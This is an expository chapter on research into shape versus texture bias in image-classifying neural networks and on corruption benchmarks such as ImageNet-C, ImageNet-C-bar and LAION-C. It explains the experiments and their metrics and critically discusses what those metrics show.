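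## Silhouettes and images whose shape and texture disagree, 2018 to 2020

A deletion test can show that a network relies on the region around a dog's head, but not whether it uses the head's outline or the texture of its fur. Until about 2018, many researchers would have guessed the outline. In the usual account, the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this account the shape hypothesis and quote versions of it from 2015 articles by Kriegeskorte and by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

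There was some evidence that networks relied on shape. The projections that Zeiler and Fergus made from high-level channels often showed object parts. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck reported in 2016 that networks recognised 80–90% of a set of coloured line drawings, about 70% without the colour, and about 40% as black silhouettes. Other results suggested that networks relied on texture. Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets, which classify an image from small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. A BagNet with patches of only 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct class in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

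The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. In a 1988 experiment by Landau, Smith and Jones, described in Scientific American, a researcher showed a child a wooden object, called it a "dax", and then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but differed in size or were made of cloth or sponge, while others had the same size and texture but a different shape. According to a grant summary on Grantome, two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the name to objects of the same shape, whatever their texture or size. The standard version of this task uses simple objects whose shapes match exactly, so *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* treats it as a test of whether children know that shape matters for naming, not how well they perceive complicated shapes.

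Ritter and colleagues applied the idea to networks in 2017 and found that shape mattered more than colour. Later tests compared shape with texture instead, and used familiar objects with no new names to learn.

### What a silhouette leaves out

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) collected pictures that people can recognise by shape alone and gave them to two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. In the table, a picture counts as recognised if the right class was among the network's top five of 1,000 classes.

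| Pictures | What they keep | What they remove or replace | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 glass figurines | outer and inner contours, solid form | usual colour, texture and background | 2 | 0 |
| 40 outline drawings | outer contour, as a thin line | colour, shading, texture, inner detail, background | 2 | 1 |
| 40 black silhouettes | outer contour, as the border of a dark area | colour, shading, texture, inner detail, background | 20 | 15 |

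Neither network's first choice was right for any figurine or outline drawing. But a poor result on such pictures need not come from how a network handles shape. VGG-19 recognised 20 of Baker and colleagues' 40 black silhouettes, but it did worse when they changed how the figures were drawn and kept the contours the same. It recognised three as outlines, seven in white on black, and nine in red on white. For example, it recognised a cannon in black but classified it as a "fire engine" in red.

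Some of these failures probably occurred because the images resembled training photographs of other objects. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the 40 outline drawings, which, like photographs of envelopes, are mostly white with thin dark lines. Black silhouettes look more like ordinary photographs taken against a bright light, which may be why they were classified most accurately.

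Baker and colleagues also describe what they call the latency problem. A network may extract shape from an image, but other cues may outweigh it in the final answer. Suppose a network needs both a four-legged outline and fur before it answers "dog". It will fail on every silhouette of a dog, but it will also do worse on ordinary photographs with distorted outlines. Its failure on silhouettes shows that shape alone is not enough for the right answer, but it doesn't show that the network ignores shape.

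Baker and colleagues also filled the 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half manufactured objects, with the surfaces of other things. They gave a teapot the surface of a golf ball, for example. VGG-19's top label matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. It labeled an airplane with an otter's fur "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When they compared only the scores for the two correct labels, the texture label scored higher on 23 images and the shape label on 17. The shape label scored higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

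Baker and colleagues suspected that the network was responding to short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and not to how the parts fit together. To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still recognised five, while ten people who saw each picture for a second named only 23% of the scrambled objects. The researchers then put the parts back and gave each silhouette a jagged, saw-toothed edge. VGG-19 now recognised none of the six, while another ten people named 92%. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks use local features of contours but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

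Six pictures are a small sample for so general a conclusion. The saw-teeth also seem to have added a misleading cue while removing local contours, since VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The network may have had some information about overall shape that this cue outweighed, much as a grey square can lower a score by suggesting a crossword puzzle.

### How style transfer makes a cue-conflict image

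Geirhos and colleagues faced the same problem. Their networks did worse than people on silhouettes and much worse on edge drawings, but both kinds of picture are very unlike the training photographs. The team therefore used *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and look more natural than a sketch.

They used 16 everyday classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, knife, bottle, oven and keyboard). They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds for the shapes, ten per class, and 48 photographs for the textures, three per class. Animal textures are patches of skin or fur. Few manufactured objects have a distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" is a picture crowded with bottles. They kept only source photographs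 that all four of their networks classified correctly, so if a network later failed to follow a cue, it was not because it had never recognised the source photograph.

Style transfer, a method by Gatys and colleagues, combines two such photographs with the help of a network that has already learned to classify images:

1. Run the object photograph through the network and record the activations at every position in a chosen layer. These capture the layout of the object.
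2. Run the texture photograph through the network. In several layers, record how strongly each pair of channels is active together, added up over the whole picture. For channels *i* and *j* with activations *a*ᵢ(*p*) and *a*ⱼ(*p*) at position *p*, this is *G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ(*p*)*a*ⱼ(*p*), summed over all *p*.
3. Take a new image and adjust its pixels little by little, so that its activations approach those of the object photograph and its *G* values approach those of the texture photograph.

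Summing over positions discards location, so the *G* values describe the fur or skin but not the animal's outline. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with a score of 71%. After style transfer from a photograph of elephant skin, the picture still had the outline of a cat, but the network classified it as "Indian elephant" with a score of 64%, and none of its top three predictions was a kind of cat.

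The 160 shapes and 48 textures could make 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. One person can get through all 1,280 images in a 47-minute session. The analysis excludes 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class, such as bicycle, because they contain no conflict. This leaves 1,200.

### The shape-bias score

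Ten people saw the cue-conflict images in a dark cabin. Each trial began with a small square to look at, followed by the image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures) and then visual noise. The noise was meant to limit later stages of human visual processing, which the networks do not have. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' answers from the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

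If *S* is the number of images that get the shape's class as the answer and *T* the number that get the texture's class, then:

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks followed texture more often than shape, though AlexNet did so by a modest margin.

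Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, and the other 39.9% of the images don't affect the result. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, VGG-19's first choice matched the shape five times and the texture four times, so the same formula gives 56% and makes the network look shape-biased. However, the shape label scored higher than the texture label only 42.5% of the time.

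The score also varies between networks of the same design. The AlexNet that Hermann and colleagues trained scored 28.2% on the same images, almost 15 points below the one Geirhos and colleagues tested. The three designs tested in both studies ranked in the same order.

The human score also needs careful interpretation. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but they still tended to choose the shape. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants identified the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. People may therefore follow shape in these images partly because they can hardly recognise the textures. Hermann and colleagues add that style transfer uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the test images are not independent of the kind of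 network under test.

In another control, which avoided style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture photographs, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and showed them to 32 people and the same four networks. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the style-transfer images, which fits the near tie that Baker and colleagues found. Geirhos and colleagues trust the silhouettes less because they do not separate shape from texture cleanly. For instance, some silhouettes are filled with whole bottles, which have shapes of their own. Still, the size of the preference depends on how the images were made, and later studies that used other images reopened the question of what the score measures.

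### Training on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause, since BagNets had classified most of ImageNet using only small patches. To remove this shortcut, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. The result, *Stylized-ImageNet*, keeps most of the objects' shapes but gives them brushwork unrelated to their class. They used a faster style transfer method than they had for the test images, partly so that a network could not do well on the test merely by adapting to one technique.

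The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches reached 10% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on the stylized images, against 70% on the photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylized images, so classifying them seems to require information from larger areas. This ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on photographs. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 82.6%, whereas the ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on the stylized images.

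They then distorted photographs in ways that were not used to train either network, such as adding noise or lowering the contrast. The network trained on stylized images kept more of its accuracy under almost every distortion and came close to human performance, but blur reduced its accuracy more than the other network's. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

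They attributed the gains to shape, on the grounds that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Their broader comparison of ResNet-50s makes this less clear. It includes ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, and a separate task of locating objects in photographs:

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet (top answer) | Object detection score | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
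|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| stylized images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, but it did no better than the ordinary network at detection and slightly worse on the corruptions. Its accuracy on clean photographs was much lower to begin with, which probably hides some real robustness. Still, detection and corruption results improved only when training included both stylized images and ordinary photographs. Greater variety in the training images could explain those improvements just as well as shape bias could, and later studies used fixed sets of corruptions to try to separate the two explanations.

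### What moves the score

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two differ. The cleanest case used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter (the texture) form a large letter (the shape), such as an H made of small Ts. Shape and texture therefore come from the same alphabet. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. This suggested that the preference for texture comes from something in ImageNet training.

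One suspected cause of texture bias was *augmentation*, the random changes made to training photographs to add variety. The standard method crops a photograph to a random region, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop can lose most of a dog's outline and still contain plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

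They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Matches shape | Matches texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
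| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last two networks classify by shape more often than by texture, although neither was trained on stylized images. The share of images that get neither the shape nor the texture answer is close to 40% in every row, so the score rises here because shape answers replaced texture answers.

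A higher shape bias does not always mean that a network is much better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues also compared *training objectives*, the tasks that a network learns to perform. Some of these need no class labels, such as working out whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. To test the resulting networks on the same images, they kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels. A ResNet-50 trained on rotations had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels throughout. The difference arose mainly because the rotation-trained network matched the texture on only 29.8% of the images instead of 48.2%, while it matched the shape on 14.2% instead of 13.5%.

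Another objective, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to differently altered copies of the same photograph. It raised the shape bias to 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations, which include colour distortion and blur, reached 40.4%, so the objective itself seems to have contributed little. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, also made little difference, with scores of 20.2% for attention and 23.2% for convolution.

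### Shape information in networks that follow texture

Hermann and colleagues also tested directly for shape information that a network's answers do not reveal. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with central crops and recorded their activations for the cue-conflict images. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the shape class from the activations of one layer, and another to predict the texture class. This technique is called *decoding*. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

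The classifiers identified the shape for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6% from the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Yet an AlexNet trained with central crops itself answered with the shape for only 19.3%. From ResNet-50's output just before the final averaging step, the classifiers identified the shape for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. Shape became harder to decode after these points in both networks, which suggests that the final stages discard some shape information.

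Decoding shows that a layer contains information, not that the network uses it. A linear classifier trained to find shape may pick up patterns that the network's own final layers ignore. It may also succeed partly by using local pieces of contour, which Baker and colleagues thought the networks did represent. Hermann and colleagues have some evidence that local pieces are not enough, since a BagNet limited to patches of 17 × 17 pixels learned to name the shapes in these images less well than the textures. AlexNet was also one of the two networks that had failed on the glass figurines and outline drawings, so it may hold a good deal of information about shape and still give answers that do not reflect it.

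## Fixed sets of image corruptions and how far their results carry over, 2018 to 2025

The corruption errors that fell after training on stylized images were measured on ImageNet-C, for years the standard test suite of altered photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it so that researchers would all test networks on the same alterations and could not pick ones that favored a new method. A *corruption* is a perturbation that imitates a common fault in photographs, such as camera shake or fog. It is not tailored to the network under test, unlike an *adversarial* perturbation, which is a tiny change calculated to make a particular network fail.

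### Fifteen corruptions and one average

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, so every photograph in ImageNet's validation set has 75 altered versions. Some corruptions also vary at random, so no two pictures get the same fog. Researchers are not supposed to train on any of these 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others, including speckle noise and raindrops on the lens, for use while developing a method.

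Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each type compares a network *f* with AlexNet. If *E* is the share of wrong answers at severity *s* under corruption *c*, then:

corruption error = 100 × Σ *E*ₛ,꜀(*f*) / Σ *E*ₛ,꜀(AlexNet), summed over the five severities

A ResNet-50 scores 66 for fog, so it makes about two thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does. The average over all 15 corruption types is the *mean corruption error*, which is 76.7 for this ResNet-50.

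A network can get a low score by being more accurate on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted photographs before dividing by the same difference for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 is wrong on 23.9% of clean photographs and AlexNet on 43.5%. The ResNet-50's relative score is 105.0, which means corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs.

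### From error rates to claims about cues

These scores count mistakes, but researchers have often used them to argue about what a network relies on. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the lower errors of two later convolutional designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt, as clear evidence of "superior representations". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues attributed the robustness of the networks they trained on stylized images to those networks' reliance on shape.

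Arguments of this kind start with a corruption that damages one cue, such as texture, and spares another, such as shape. If the network copes with the corruption, the conclusion is that it relies on the spared cue. This follows only if the network has no other way of coping. It may instead have learned to handle that particular corruption, in which case its score is weak evidence about which cues it uses and may not carry over to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected scores to carry over because their corruptions were "diverse and numerous".

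### Training on one noise and testing on another

An experiment from the year before gave reason for doubt. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 everyday classes. The distortions included uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. These two look much alike to people.

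Networks trained on a single distortion were much better than people at recognising objects under that distortion. But a network trained on one of the two kinds of noise was close to chance on the other. Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks each learned eight distortions well, but each was trained without one of the two kinds of noise. On the missing noise they were right only 11–14% of the time, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it and about 6% for guessing.

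Training on salt-and-pepper noise more likely taught the network something specific to isolated black and white pixels than a reliance on outlines. A network that relied on outlines should also have done fairly well under uniform noise, which leaves them about as visible.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found much better transfer in a similar experiment on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption to the small CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy under impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for a network trained on clean pictures. Under Gaussian blur it was 94.5%, compared with 72.7%.

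However, the training set included corruptions that closely resembled the left-out ones, such as speckle noise for impulse noise and defocus blur for Gaussian blur. The noise was also milder, since an ordinary network still classified more than half the pictures correctly. Transfer between corruptions is therefore possible, but it seems to depend on how severe they are and how much they resemble each other. The resemblance has to matter to a network, because uniform and salt-and-pepper noise already look similar enough to people.

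### Fine detail and broad variation

Yin and colleagues proposed that the relevant resemblance is in spatial frequency. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns of different widths, with gradual changes in brightness at low frequencies and fine detail at high frequencies. Noise has more high-frequency energy than natural images do. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low ones.

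This could explain why, in earlier experiments, training on images with Gaussian noise made networks more robust to noise and many blurs but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, had a similar effect. Yin and colleagues suggested that both methods teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad variation, so it performs worse when a corruption disturbs that variation.

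They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The networks with noise or adversarial training were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. They also put a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail from its input. This forces the network to rely on low frequencies, so its scores can be used as a reference for that reliance. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

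| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | Fine detail filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

All three altered networks do better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. The filtered network gives stronger evidence than usual about what a network relies on, because the researchers fixed what information it could use and then found the same pattern.

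The averages hide the pattern, and whether they show improvement or decline can depend on how researchers compute them. On shot noise and fog alone, training with noise raises average accuracy from 78.9% to 82.1%. Compared with the ordinary network, the error rate is 2.8 times as high under fog, rising from 10.0% to 28.1%, and 0.24 times as high under shot noise. With the ordinary network as the baseline, the mean corruption error is (280 + 24) / 2 = 152, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100. Dividing by a baseline gives extra weight to corruptions that the baseline network handles well.

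Frequency content does not fully explain how robustness carries over from one corruption to another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy.

Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from a network's gradients and found that it depended on the data set, training method and architecture.

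### Gains that shrink on dissimilar corruptions

A similarity measure based on a network's activations might work better than one based on frequency alone. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) devised such a measure in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* to compare training augmentations with test corruptions. They argued that excluding the test corruptions from training is not enough, because an augmentation can closely resemble one of them. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something much like motion blur, and training on such pictures makes networks more robust to motion blur.

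To describe an image change *t*, they apply it to a sample of pictures and record how the activations *h* in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network shift on average:

*v*(*t*) = average over pictures *x* of [*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*)]

They then draw up to 100,000 random examples *a* of an augmentation and find the one closest to the average example of a corruption *c*:

minimal sample distance = smallest value of ‖*v*(*a*) − average *v*(*c*)‖ over all sampled *a*

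The measure uses the smallest distance rather than the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When a network was trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. The measure predicted errors fairly well. Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, its rank correlation with the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with brightness among the exceptions.

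Mintun and colleagues next built a test suite, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). From 30 new corruptions, they picked ten that were as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C but equally hard on average for a network with standard training. They chose the selection method before seeing how any special augmentation performed. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks and, in the last two columns, how many points each augmentation gains over standard training.

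| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of image changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| stylized images and photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (several blended changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

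AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as much larger training sets, show no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder for every network.

The similarity measure is imperfect. It placed one of the new corruptions, a noise of scattered dark pixels, far from impulse noise, although the two are alike in concept and most of the augmentations helped greatly with both. It also does not readily explain the drop for stylized images, which look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylization mainly varies texture and so helps most against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

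### Whether shape bias explains the gains

That suggestion competes with the original explanation, that stylized training helps by making networks rely on shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by raising shape bias in another way. They pre-trained networks on edge maps that another neural network had produced from the training photographs. An edge map keeps contours and removes most texture, but it does not add the varied brushwork and colour that stylization does.

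Training with edge maps and training with style-based augmentation both raised shape bias, but only the style-based augmentation considerably improved robustness to corruptions. Edge maps did not improve it consistently. If shape bias caused the robustness, both kinds of training should have helped. Mummadi and colleagues propose that stylization works as ordinary data augmentation and that the higher shape bias is largely a by-product.

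The result is evidence against the claim that a higher shape-bias score is *sufficient* for robustness, though some kinds of shape information may still help. A network trained on thin, clean contours could score high for shape on cue-conflict images and still depend on the edges that noise and blur damage. After this result, a better corruption score can't be taken as direct evidence that a network relies more on shape.

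### From artificial corruptions to new photographs

Researchers also use unaltered photographs to test how far results carry over. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. These included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set. Networks do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

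More accurate networks usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from accuracy. They imagine one network that falls from 80% on the standard photographs to 75% on the new ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points where the first lost five. They fitted a curve β to 78 standard networks, which gives the accuracy on new photographs that one would expect from a network's ordinary accuracy. A network's *effective robustness* is its distance above or below the curve:

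ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard photographs)

Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, accounting for about 6% of the variation. The correlation for adversarial perturbations was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on brightness changes or blur did not make networks substantially more robust to the new data sets.

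One exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, on which a combination of two augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that artificial corruptions may predict performance on natural images when the two produce similar activations in a network. This would explain why studies of the question have disagreed.

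Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a set of corruptions that better predicts robustness to natural shifts. They first measured how much 40 candidate corruptions overlap. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and a network trained on noise keeps 70%. Training on noise then provides half the benefit of training on blur. The *overlapping score* is the average of this fraction and the fraction obtained by swapping noise and blur, with negative results set to zero.

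The researchers grouped corruptions with similar scores into six categories, including spatial changes, blurs, lighting and colour. They checked the grouping on 21 other networks. The accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if both corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different categories.

They then assembled thousands of small test suites at random and compared them with five sets of natural images. Suites that covered more categories of corruption were slightly better at predicting losses on these images. On ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed at odd angles and against varied backgrounds, the average correlation for suites of six corruptions was 0.695 when they covered two categories and 0.757 when they covered all six. The other four sets showed the same trend.

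These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 from Taori and colleagues, but they measure something different. Laugros and colleagues compared raw accuracy losses, without correcting for each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and their networks ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt. If stronger networks lose less accuracy on every test, that alone produces a sizeable correlation.

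### How much evidence fifteen tests provide

The correlations between corruptions also determine how much a long test suite adds to a short one. Suppose that *n* tests have results with the same variance σ², and that every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. The average of *m* independent tests would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent tests that would be as informative:

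effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For 15 tests with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.6) = 15 / 9.4, or about 1.6. More tests of the same kind hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, about 1.7 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number for 15 tests would be 6.25.

The formula assumes equal correlations, but the results of Laugros and colleagues show that correlations between real corruptions differ. If the variances are still equal, the average correlation over all pairs can replace *r*. For example, if ImageNet-C's four groups behaved like Laugros and colleagues' categories, the correlations would be 0.67 within a group and 0.10 between groups. Of the 105 pairs, 21 are within a group, so the average correlation would be (21 × 0.67 + 84 × 0.10) / 105 = 0.21. The 15 corruptions would then be equivalent to about 3.8 independent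 tests. Six corruptions from six different groups would be equivalent to 6 / 1.5 = 4, slightly more than all 15.

High correlation between the tests in a suite is a problem when they resemble one another more than they resemble the corruptions left out. If every corruption a network might meet had a correlation of 0.6 with every other, a few tests would be enough to predict the rest. Mintun and colleagues make a similar point when they compare corruptions to the examples in a data set and call the effective size "tiny". They show how fragile the averages are by removing two of their ten new corruptions, which leaves AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian with errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

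The same arithmetic applies to many test images made from a few originals. If a network fails on one altered version of a photograph, it is more likely to fail on the others, perhaps because the object is small or oddly lit. For example, a set of 1,000 test images might contain 50 versions of each of 20 photographs. If results have a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same photograph and are uncorrelated between different photographs, the set is equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39, independent images.

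The standard shape-bias test has 1,200 cue-conflict images made from 160 shape photographs, an average of 7.5 images per photograph. If a network's answers to images from the same photograph had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 images would provide about as much information as 280 independent ones, and less still because they also share 48 textures. The true correlation may differ from 0.5, and researchers can estimate it from the network's answers.

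Adding photographs to a corruption benchmark makes its measurements more precise, but testing a network on other kinds of corruption requires adding those corruptions. ImageNet-C applies its 75 alterations to 50,000 photographs, so it measures accuracy under its simulated fog very precisely. That precision doesn't help predict accuracy under a different kind of corruption. Researchers can sometimes learn more from a few images chosen because competing explanations of a network predict different outputs for them.

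### Whether old corruptions are still unfamiliar

All of this assumes that the corruptions are new to the network. That was reasonable for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but many later networks were trained on huge collections of web images, such as LAION. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a network has seen such images before.

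They made six corruptions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of a picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with patches from other photographs.
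- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li and colleagues checked that the LAION-C corruptions are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C by comparing the activations that image collections produce in a network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, with larger numbers meaning less similar. Networks also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because the corruptions might destroy the information needed to recognise anything. Li and colleagues tested this by retraining a large vision transformer on corrupted photographs. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so the corruptions had left much of the information intact.

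They then compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes. The best network averaged 67.5% accuracy, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Two general-purpose models that also handle text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but newer models have replaced both. In 2018, people had been clearly better than networks at recognising objects under most unfamiliar distortions.

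The networks with the highest scores did not make the same mistakes as people. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which a network and a person are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. No network scored above about 0.45.

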